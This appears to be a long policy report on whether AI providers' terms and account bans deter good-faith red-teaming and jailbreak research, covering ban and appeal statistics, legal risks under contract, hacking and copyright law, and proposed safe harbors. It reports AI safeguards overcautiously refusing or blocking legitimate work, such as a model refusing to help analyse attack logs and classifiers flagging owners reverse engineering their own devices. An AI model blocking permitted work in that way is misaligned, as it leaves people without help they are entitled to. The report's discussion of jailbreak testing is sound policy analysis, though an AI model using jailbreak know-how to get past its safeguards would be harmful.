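A severity scale only helps with flaws that somebody has reported. Supporters of a safe harbor believe that many flaws go unreported because providers' terms and account bans deter careful people. A tester is deterred if she drops, narrows or delays a study because of what the provider might do to her. Deterrence is hard to observe because a study that never happened leaves no paper or banned account.

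### What would count as evidence

Documented bans are the easiest evidence to check, because the user often has a dated email from the provider with a stated reason. But a ban doesn't show that anyone else changed their plans, and a person banned for testing evidently wasn't deterred beforehand. The people whose bans become known also tend to have enough followers to draw attention to them, and theirs is often the only account of what led up to the ban.

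Researchers' accounts of work they avoided bear directly on whether the terms deter research, but they are hard to verify. A researcher who wants better access to a model has a reason to blame the terms for a project that might have failed anyway. The accounts behind the 2024 safe harbor proposal were informal and left out people who never started such research. A survey asking a random sample of AI researchers what work they had dropped and why would provide much stronger evidence.

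Researchers' work on open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves, can also be compared with their work on closed models, which they can use only through a company's service. No provider can lock a researcher out of a copy on her own computer. If researchers attack open models far more often, fear of bans might be the reason, but they also have other reasons to choose open models.

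All of this evidence misses studies that go ahead in a weaker form. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for evaluators who work under an agreement with a developer, argues that legal protection can reduce evaluators' incentive to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. Uninvited testers, who have no agreement, presumably feel the same pressure. The argument is plausible, but knowing which papers were published doesn't tell us how many had softened conclusions.

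### Seven companies in 2024

In their 2024 safe harbor paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies, looking at what access each gave, whether it protected researchers, and how openly it enforced its rules.

| Company | Access beyond the model's answers | Safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons for blocking | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
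| OpenAI | Some of the model's output probabilities | Security and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | None | No | In part | No |
| Anthropic | None | Security only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Meta | The whole model, to download | Security only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | None | No | No | Yes |
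| Cohere | None | Adversarial tests allowed if disclosed | No | No | No |

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) found no formal appeals process for researchers who lost accounts at Google, Anthropic, Meta or Cohere. It reports suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. The paper withholds the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check or count them.

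In a less careful Stanford brief that followed in 2025, Klyman and colleagues write that companies "often" block safety research with restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The 2024 paper supports the claim about terms but not the one about suspensions, and it describes OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax".

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes only one case in any detail, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him, without warning or explanation, during his research into its copying. The company gave suspended users no refund, which could soon cost them hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts. Southen kept going, but the case shows that testing could be expensive, and someone with less money or patience might well have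 stopped. Because his research concerned copyright, the case is weaker evidence of how a company would treat someone who reports a jailbreak.

In September 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to people who tried to find out how its new model, o1, reasoned before answering. The emails told them to "halt this activity" or risk losing access to the model, according to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*. One user claimed that using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger a warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got one in the chat window after telling the model not to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models* reports that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying to jailbreak the model, also received an email and complained about it publicly.

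OpenAI only threatened bans in these cases, and it did so to protect something it wanted to keep secret rather than to protect the public from dangerous answers. But at least one recipient was doing security research, and a filter that reacts to a phrase regardless of what the user is asking will flag other researchers too.

OpenAI has long since replaced o1, and the table above is out of date. Google and Anthropic now let users appeal bans. But the terms are no more permissive than before, and OpenAI's now explicitly prohibit "unsolicited safety testing".

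### Anthropic's record of bans and appeals

Anthropic has also become more open about enforcement. When it launched its Transparency Hub, it promised to report periodically on bans, appeals and reversals. The reports begin with *Platform Security* (2025) and now cover two years.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
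| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

The appeal figures for late 2025 are as reproduced by No AI Lockout, a campaign on behalf of people who have lost accounts.

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. This could mean either that Anthropic started banning more people by mistake or that its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

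The number of mistaken bans in early 2026 is very uncertain. It is probably higher than the 42,000 that were reversed, since some innocent users will have given up or opened an account elsewhere. It is surely lower than about 1.2 million, which would be the total if people who didn't appeal had been banned in error as often as those who did. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

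A banned researcher can't finish her experiment, but she may still be able to recover her past conversations. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose consumer accounts the company has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data.

### The "cyber abuse" bans of autumn 2026

Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that OpenAI had banned, restricted or warned some people who used AI coding agents to reverse engineer their own gadgets. One ban was for "cyber abuse". In October 2026, people were studying their devices' software to learn how the devices worked and change them, which a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made easy. They put new operating systems on their televisions and revived devices that the manufacturers had abandoned.

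A security researcher who posts as log4j announced on October 23 that OpenAI had closed the researcher's account, which held about $500 in credit. Two days earlier, log4j had published a description of taking apart a 2025 Samsung television. The researcher said the work was local reverse engineering and never involved looking for malicious vulnerabilities or writing exploits. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's email didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

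The record of other cases is less complete. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* dates the first complaint to October 12. It came from someone who had lost a four-year-old account after trying the tool with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On October 26 an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that a fix was coming. A week later another developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning after asking Codex for a security review of their own code. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts were affected.

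These people were using a model as a tool, not testing its safeguards, so their bans are only indirect evidence about testers, but better evidence about mistakes and appeals. OpenAI banned at least one person for something its own engineer said it allows, and took 11 days to correct this for a researcher whose complaint had drawn wide attention. Nobody knows how long a person without an audience would have waited. A jailbreak tester is in a weaker position than log4j because she has broken the terms and can't expect OpenAI to call the ban incorrect.

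Anthropic has handled the same kind of work differently. Neither company officially bans reverse engineering, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026), but classifiers flag it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a flagged cybersecurity request to Fable or Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 4.8, and the session stays there until the user switches back. An owner who wants to fix a television gets weaker help but keeps the account. A tester benefits less, because the rest of her results may come from a model she didn't intend to test.

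There is firmer evidence that restrictions move people to open models. Matt Brown, a professional penetration tester, said he was buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had already used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in, Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated the analysis of attack logs as an attack, according to 新智元. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions by the attacker.

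Brown and Hugging Face could switch tools and still do their jobs. But a researcher studying whether ChatGPT is safe can't test GLM instead, so if she stops using OpenAI's service, she can't do the study.

Some apparent cases of deterrence have other causes. Koebler also mentions the recent closure of Decomp.wtf, a project that helped people reverse engineer games. Its author said that other members of the decompilation community had objected to it and that no AI company had applied pressure.

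### Testing the chatbots that patients use

A clearer account of research that the terms got in the way of comes from medicine. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, wanted to know whether health chatbots treat different people differently, and whether they flatter users by agreeing with mistaken beliefs. They invented users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about vaccination and reproduction into longer conversations. They ran into five barriers:

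- **Questions.** Plain factual questions drew stable answers, which hid flattery that emerged only over several turns. A chatbot might give good advice about chest pain at first and then back down as the patient keeps insisting that it's nothing.
- **User profiles.** The companies don't disclose whether location, cookies, past conversations or the type of subscription affect the answers, and the researchers couldn't always reset a session to a clean start.
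- **Access.** Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing through the browser.
- **Judging.** An answer can be accurate and still be too reassuring or leave out something important. An AI model used as a judge may share the chatbot's taste for agreeable answers.
- **Change.** The companies update their models without version numbers that would let someone else repeat the study.

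Only the third of these involves the terms, and technical defenses are partly responsible for it too. Even with every company's permission, the researchers would not have known which signals shaped an answer or which version they were testing. They don't report that anyone lost an account. The study is good evidence that terms contribute to a wider access problem, but it doesn't show how much research would appear if companies changed only the terms.

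Researchers may be able to avoid the third barrier by using an API, which is built for automated requests, but Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that it may not behave like the product. Suppose a woman told a chatbot last month that she distrusts doctors, and today she asks about a lump. If the website's chatbot has access to the earlier conversation, it may soften its advice to see a doctor. A request through the API contains only what the researcher puts into it, so the same question could get a firmer answer. The website may also have additional safety layers. A good result through the API, even if correct, may therefore not describe what the patient read.

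Testing the website by hand is slow. With 50 invented users, 20 conversations each and ten messages per conversation, a team would have to send 10,000 messages. At one minute per message, that is about 167 hours of typing, which the team would have to repeat after each update. A script could do the work overnight if the companies allowed it. Under the proposed safe harbor, companies would let researchers automate such tests, with limits on request rates and logs that the company could audit.

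### What researchers choose to study

In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had the impression that most independent testing focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Researchers liked Llama partly because they could download a copy and attack it without risking an account ban. They chose OpenAI's models because these were capable, widely used and easy to access through the API. If fear of bans decided what people studied, OpenAI's models should have been less popular. OpenAI's lax enforcement may partly explain their popularity, and so may researchers' desire to test what the public uses.

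Occasionally a paper states that permission determined which models were tested. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a study of how instructions affect what red teamers look for, tested only models covered by license permission or institutional authorization. All five were open-weight. The terms didn't prevent the study, but they plausibly kept the most widely used chatbots out of it.

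Other researchers avoid closed models for reasons that have nothing to do with the terms. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) also used only open models as judges, mainly because companies update and withdraw the models they host, so nobody can repeat a measurement later. Its method also needed probabilities that the companies reveal only in part, and the researchers wanted to know what data the models had been trained on. Simply counting papers on open and closed models would give this study and the red-teaming study equal weight as evidence of deterrence.

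A fairer count would compare jailbreak research with harmless research. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of papers on ordinary tasks such as translation included a closed model but only 40 percent of papers on jailbreaks did, deterrence might explain the gap. Poor repeatability would not easily explain it, because it affects both kinds of paper. But some attacks require access to the model's internals, which would push jailbreak research toward open models whatever the terms allowed.

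### How a good detector catches the wrong people

Good-faith testers can be banned even when a provider's detector is very accurate. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers and 200 to good-faith testers. Its detector flags 90 percent of the attackers and also 90 percent of the testers, because they send the same requests. It flags only 0.01 percent of everyone else.

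The detector flags about 2,080 accounts: 900 attackers (43 percent), 180 testers (9 percent) and about 1,000 ordinary users (48 percent). More than half of the flagged people meant no harm. The detector wrongly flags only one ordinary user in 10,000, but there are so many ordinary users that these mistakes add up.

A provider that bans everyone it flags could use registration, warnings or appeals to reduce the harm to good-faith research. The table shows the effect of each measure separately, using more invented rates.

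| Policy | Attackers banned | Testers banned | Ordinary users banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at the first flag | 900 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Exempt registered testers, if half of them register | 900 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Warn first and ban at the second flag | 720 | 90 | 50 |
| Ban at the first flag, then hear appeals | 891 | 135 | 600 |

Registration helps only the testers who sign up, not ordinary users, and it would let through any attacker who lied about their purpose when registering.

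The row for warnings is based on the assumption that 80 percent of the warned attackers, half of the testers and 5 percent of the ordinary users are flagged again. Most of the ordinary users had triggered the detector by accident, and 95 percent of those warned avoid a ban. The drawback is that 180 attackers keep their accounts and the other 720 have more time before they are banned. The 90 testers who avoid a ban do so because the terms deterred them from further testing, but in the provider's statistics this looks like a success because it banned fewer innocent people.

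The table assumes that half of the testers and ordinary users appeal, along with a tenth of the attackers. It also assumes that reviewers restore the accounts of 80 percent of the ordinary users who appeal, half of the testers and a tenth of the attackers. The rate is lower for testers than for ordinary users because testers' logs do contain forbidden requests. These rates are generous, since they mean two-thirds of all appeals succeed, compared with about one in ten at Anthropic. Even people who win their appeals lose access while they wait, which for log4j meant 11 days.

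### The providers' reply

Providers can reply that few testers are banned and that most jailbreak papers appear without any penalty. Nobody seems to have counted, but there are many examples. *AI Security Leaderboard* and *ADVERSA* both reported successful attacks on closed commercial models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which investigated unofficial resellers of access to AI models, was published even though it acknowledges that buying from these services may breach the official providers' terms.

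Published papers are good evidence that the terms have not stopped outside testing, since many people do it openly and some plainly disregard the rules. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the terms deter some people, because they come from those who went ahead. A low share of testers among banned accounts also doesn't mean that few testers are banned. In the invented example, testers make up only 9 percent of the bans, yet the provider has banned 90 percent of the testers.

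Even when enforcement is lax, the risk of a ban adds up across projects. If a laboratory had a 2 percent chance of losing its shared account with each project, and ran ten projects in a year, it would have about an 18 percent chance of losing the account at least once. A cautious director might avoid jailbreak research for that reason, even though any single project would probably have gone unpunished. A provider can also become stricter without changing its terms. The description of OpenAI's enforcement as lax dates from 2024, well before the mistaken bans of autumn 2026.

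Terms of service and account bans very likely deter some good-faith research, mostly by researchers who need permission from an institution or who want to automate tests of a consumer product. The evidence so far isn't enough to estimate how much research has been lost.

### Figures that providers could publish

Anthropic's ban totals would be far more informative if the company divided them by reason, with bans for getting around safeguards counted separately from bans for spam or for opening accounts in unsupported countries. For safeguard bans, a provider could report how many people appealed on the grounds that they were doing research, how many of them got their accounts back, and how long it took. Since anyone can claim to be a researcher, an independent reviewer would need to check a sample of the claims.

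How much account bans harm good-faith research depends on how many researchers are banned and how quickly they regain access. Suppose a provider banned 20,000 accounts for jailbreaking in six months, and 30 of the people who appealed turned out to be genuine researchers. If the provider restored nearly all of their accounts within two days, the fear of bans would look exaggerated. If there were 2,000 genuine researchers and most waited six weeks or never regained access, the terms would be doing serious harm.

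A low number of banned testers would still be ambiguous, because a provider that frightened every tester away would have none to ban. The provider would also have to report how many people stopped after being warned for jailbreaking, although many of them would be attackers or merely curious. The most convincing test would come if one provider began protecting testers' accounts and its rivals didn't. Researchers could then compare how many independent studies of each company's models appeared in the year before and the year after. A rise at that company alone would be hard to explain unless the old policy had been keeping people away.

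## Is a company's promise enough, or does the law need to protect testers?

A provider could remove much of testers' fear of bans and lawsuits by changing its own policy, for example by adopting the 2024 safe harbor proposal or HackerOne's standard text. But a promise binds only the company that makes it, and the company can take it back. Whether testers also need a statute depends partly on how much legal risk they face now.

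### Contracts and hacking law

A tester's clearest legal risk is a claim for breach of contract. Terms that ban jailbreaking or unsolicited safety testing describe exactly what she does, so she could hardly argue that she complied. But a few hundred prompts from a paid account cost the provider almost nothing, so it has little loss to sue over.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more frightening because it carries criminal penalties. The Supreme Court narrowed the act's ban on exceeding authorized access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court ruled that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, and not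 by using access he already has for an improper purpose.

On that reading, someone who types a forbidden question into a chatbot from her own account probably hasn't broken the act, because the provider gave her access to the chatbot. But the Court didn't decide whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. A provider might also argue that its safeguards are a technical barrier. That argument would be weak if a jailbreak produced a bomb recipe, since the recipe comes from a model she had permission to question. It would be much stronger if she tricked an AI agent into opening another customer's files.

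Her legal risk also rises once the provider has told her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook's site after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The case predates *Van Buren*, but a tester who opens a new account after a ban would be taking a similar risk.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research makes prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act less likely. But it is an instruction to prosecutors, so a later administration can change it, and a company can still sue under the act, though it generally has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. HackerOne has pushed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to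 all AI research".

### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from section 1201, the copyright rule against bypassing access controls such as the encryption on a DVD. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have an exemption.

In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and an industry coalition called the Hacking Policy Council supported him, and wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics, including several people behind the 2024 safe harbor proposal, also supported him.

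The request had support in government. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register on these requests, said it would support an exemption similar to the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

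The opponents were an association of app developers, a coalition of copyright owners, and the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The Office lists no AI developer among them. Because manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions, the disc licensors worried that a right to bypass protection on any device running AI might become a right to copy films. Opponents also argued that the supporters hadn't shown which technical measures they needed to bypass, and that terms of service were the real obstacle.

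The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last point and recommended refusing the request. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Perlmutter called the research socially important and thought that copyright law would probably treat it as fair use. But she found that section 1201 wasn't what stood in the researchers' way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) goes through the three barriers that supporters had named:

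- **Accounts.** A login does control access, and section 1201 could apply to someone who hacked it. But a researcher who opens a new account or borrows a colleague's is using valid credentials. Most federal trial courts that have ruled on the question don't count that as circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** These require users to wait, not to supply a password or key. A script that slows down when it gets an error message is obeying the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one.
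- **Safeguards.** Users don't have to supply anything special to get past filters and refusal training, which let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts. As far as the Office could tell, the system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other. If the tester suffers for it, that is because of how the provider interprets its terms.

Supporters of the exemption had cited the 2024 safe harbor paper, which acknowledges that protection from lawsuits doesn't prevent account suspensions. The Office quoted that passage to show that an exemption wouldn't solve the problem. In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that the number of signatures on the open letter showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures show that many people were worried, but not which law worried them or whether any of them had dropped a study.

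The supporters still got part of what they wanted. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that techniques for testing AI don't violate section 1201, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* presents the reasoning behind the refusal as welcome confirmation. If a provider sued a tester under section 1201, she could cite that reasoning, but it would protect her less than an exemption, because the Office described the record as thin and a court could disagree. The Office also considered only services that run on a company's own computers, so a researcher who decrypts a model stored on a phone to study it might still break the law.

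The table applies these rules to things a tester might do.

| What the tester does | Breach of contract | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends jailbreak prompts from her own account | Yes, if the terms forbid it | Unlikely since *Van Buren* | Unlikely, in the Office's view |
| Runs a script that keeps within the rate limit | Only if the terms forbid scripts | Unlikely | Unlikely, in the Office's view |
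| Opens a new account after a ban | Yes, if the terms forbid it | Possible, because the provider has withdrawn permission | Unlikely, in the Office's view |
| Breaks through a login to reach a closed system | Yes | Yes | Quite possibly |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for the next round into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026, to send evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The Office's summary doesn't list all ten, so it is unconfirmed whether AI research is among them. In 2024 the Office invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work. They would need better evidence than last time, since the Office has already found that the prompts, scripts and extra accounts they described probably don't violate section 1201.

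### When the flaw isn't a security flaw

Existing protections were written with security in mind. Supporters of the 2024 request pointed out that the current section 1201 exemption may not cover someone who tests an AI system for racial discrimination, and Cohen's remark about the Justice Department's policy raises the same doubt.

Suppose two people test a bank's chatbot. One gets it to reveal other customers' balances. The other shows that it gives worse mortgage advice to people whose names suggest they are Black. The leak is a security flaw by any definition. The biased advice may not be, so the person who found it might have less protection, even though the bias could do more damage. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon falls between the two, because it defeats a safeguard but leaves the provider's computers as secure as before.

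One study in the Copyright Office's record tested 13 kinds of forbidden output, from malware to legal opinions, and the researchers' methods hardly changed from one to the next. The Office was therefore willing to consider "AI trustworthiness research" as a single category. This is a good argument for basing any future protection on how people test, so that testers don't lose it because their results turn out to concern bias instead of security.

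Even under a broader definition, the provider could close her account, because none of the laws discussed so far requires it to keep serving a customer it wants to remove. If the Office was right that the provider's control of the service is the main barrier, a law that only blocked lawsuits would bring back relatively little research. It might help people whose employers' lawyers won't approve the testing, but they would need accounts too.

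### What lawmakers have done so far

The European Union has gone further than the United States, though mainly for evaluators whom companies choose. Providers can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, the Code requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models.

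The Code, published in July 2025, also covers testing after release. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

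This commitment comes close to the combined legal and technical protection that researchers asked for in 2024. But it covers only evaluators whom a signatory has accepted, not someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account. It also applies only to companies that have signed, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Recent American laws mostly concern people with a formal tie to the company. Illinois' SB 315, a 2026 law, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to contract with an independent auditor every year. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report serious dangers at their company. This whistleblower protection doesn't help an uninvited tester, because she doesn't work for the company.

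An amendment drafted in June for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would shield companies and other private bodies from antitrust claims when they share information about AI security risks in good faith. Providers could then warn one another about a jailbreak with less legal risk. The amendment would also cover agreements to delay or limit the release or testing of AI, if the parties notified the Attorney General first. Neither provision would help a tester whom a provider accused of hacking or breaking its terms.

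An older bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, came closer to meeting outside testers' needs because it would have created a safe harbor for research on social media. In their 2024 memo to Congress, Klyman and colleagues warned that the bill probably left out services such as OpenAI's API, and they asked Congress to add generative AI. They had also joined the request for a section 1201 exemption, but they told Congress that the exemption wouldn't be enough because researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

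### Speed against reach

The main advantage of a voluntary promise is speed. A company can publish one in a day and revise it when a new product creates new risks. The current round of copyright exemptions opened in June 2026, but any exemption it produces won't take effect until October 2027, by which time providers will have released several new models.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that both companies and lawmakers should protect good-faith testing, and that companies needn't wait for legislation. A provider could state on its website what people may test, open reporting channels for many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against anyone who finds a weakness.

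*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a firmer promise for evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The company would write a safe harbor into its agreement with them. The agreement would list the protected activities and the circumstances in which protection ends. It would also set out what happens if a court orders either side to hand over information, and it would preserve the evaluators' right to blow the whistle.

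An evaluator can enforce a signed contract, and the company can't quietly edit it as it could a web page. But it is hard to decide what the contract should cover. Suppose a contract authorizes an evaluator to test how a company monitors its AI agents, and she follows a suspicious log entry into a billing system that the contract doesn't mention. She may have lost her protection, even if what she found is important. Contracts also take time to negotiate, so they suit a handful of invited evaluators much better than thousands of strangers.

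Testers with no ties to a company have to rely on its public promises, which it can withdraw. If it did so halfway through a study, the tester could argue that her earlier work was authorized at the time, but she couldn't safely finish. A company is also most likely to regret its promise when outsiders are finding embarrassing flaws.

Some companies never make a promise. A researcher who wants to compare five chatbots needs permission from five providers. If one refuses, she has to leave out its chatbot or test it without permission and risk legal action, and the provider that refuses may well be the one with the most to hide. A statute would bind all five. It could also limit criminal charges, which a company cannot rule out.

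The drawback of legal protection is that legislators have to decide in advance who deserves it, and the 2024 copyright request shows how easily that can go wrong. Weiss asked for the right to study bias in generative AI models, but others expanded the request until it covered any computer program on a device that runs an AI system. A lawyer for the copyright owners complained that this meant "any computer under the sun". Supporters also replaced "alignment research" with "trustworthiness research" partway through, because the second term was more common and had a broader definition.

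For a chatbot on a company's servers, the draft exemption would have protected only people who had the operator's authorization. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed out that someone with the operator's permission doesn't need an exemption.

### A safe harbor with conditions

Brundage and colleagues try to avoid these problems by attaching conditions. Their safe harbor would protect people from both lawsuits and account suspensions if they:

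- test in good faith under published rules of engagement;
- disclose what they find responsibly;
- do not take or misuse sensitive information;
- do nothing that would independently break the law.

The statute could be fairly short. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might refer to best practices from a new oversight body, modeled on the board that supervises auditors of American public companies. That body could update its rules on testing AI agents, for example, without waiting for Congress to pass another law.

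The last condition needs careful drafting. If anyone who breaks the law loses protection, a tester could lose the safe harbor when a provider accuses her of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is exactly when she needs it. The word "independently" presumably means that she must have committed some other offense, such as stealing customers' data. A statute would have to name the claims it blocks, including those under state hacking laws.

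Brundage and colleagues also worry about creating what they call a liability gap. Suppose an auditor approves a company's safeguards, and a criminal then gets past them and harms someone. If a safe harbor protects the auditor, and the company can escape blame by pointing to the audit, the victim can't hold either of them liable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want any protection to leave either the company or the auditor liable.

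This worry applies mostly to auditors. Customers and insurers may rely on an auditor's approval, but an uninvited tester who reports a jailbreak hasn't approved anything, and the provider remains responsible for its product. Lawmakers could therefore protect outside testers first and address the harder question of auditors' liability later.

### Attackers who call themselves researchers

Opponents can object that a legal right to test would give criminals a ready-made defense. A company's promise raises the same worry, but the company could withdraw that promise if people abused it, which it couldn't do with a protection set by statute.

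Brundage and colleagues follow the 2024 proposal in making protection depend on conduct, judged after a dispute arises. The person claiming protection would have to show that she had met the conditions. Suppose two people each spend a week getting ransomware code out of the same chatbot, and their logs look alike. One then reports the method to the provider, deletes the code and agrees to wait before publishing, while the other keeps the code and tells nobody. A court can easily tell them apart months later, even if both called themselves researchers from the start.

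An attacker might use a jailbreak for a month and then report it to claim legal protection. The law could make this harder by setting a deadline for reporting, denying protection for harm caused with the outputs, and excluding people who report only after an investigator has contacted them. Some attackers would still get protection. But many attackers hide their identities or live abroad, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to stop them anyway, and the provider could still block their prompts.

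Conditions leave honest testers with some uncertainty. A tester can't be sure before she starts that a court will accept her account, and she might have to pay a lawyer even if she wins. Precise rules would help her more than a general standard of good faith, because she can follow a rule like "report within seven days" and prove that she did with a dated email.

Accounts need a different arrangement, because a provider can't wait three months while someone collects dangerous answers. A statute could require the process of suspension and independent appeal in the 2024 proposal. The provider could still act in an emergency, but it would no longer make the final decision about a person who may have embarrassed it. A voluntary promise is least likely to solve that part of the problem.
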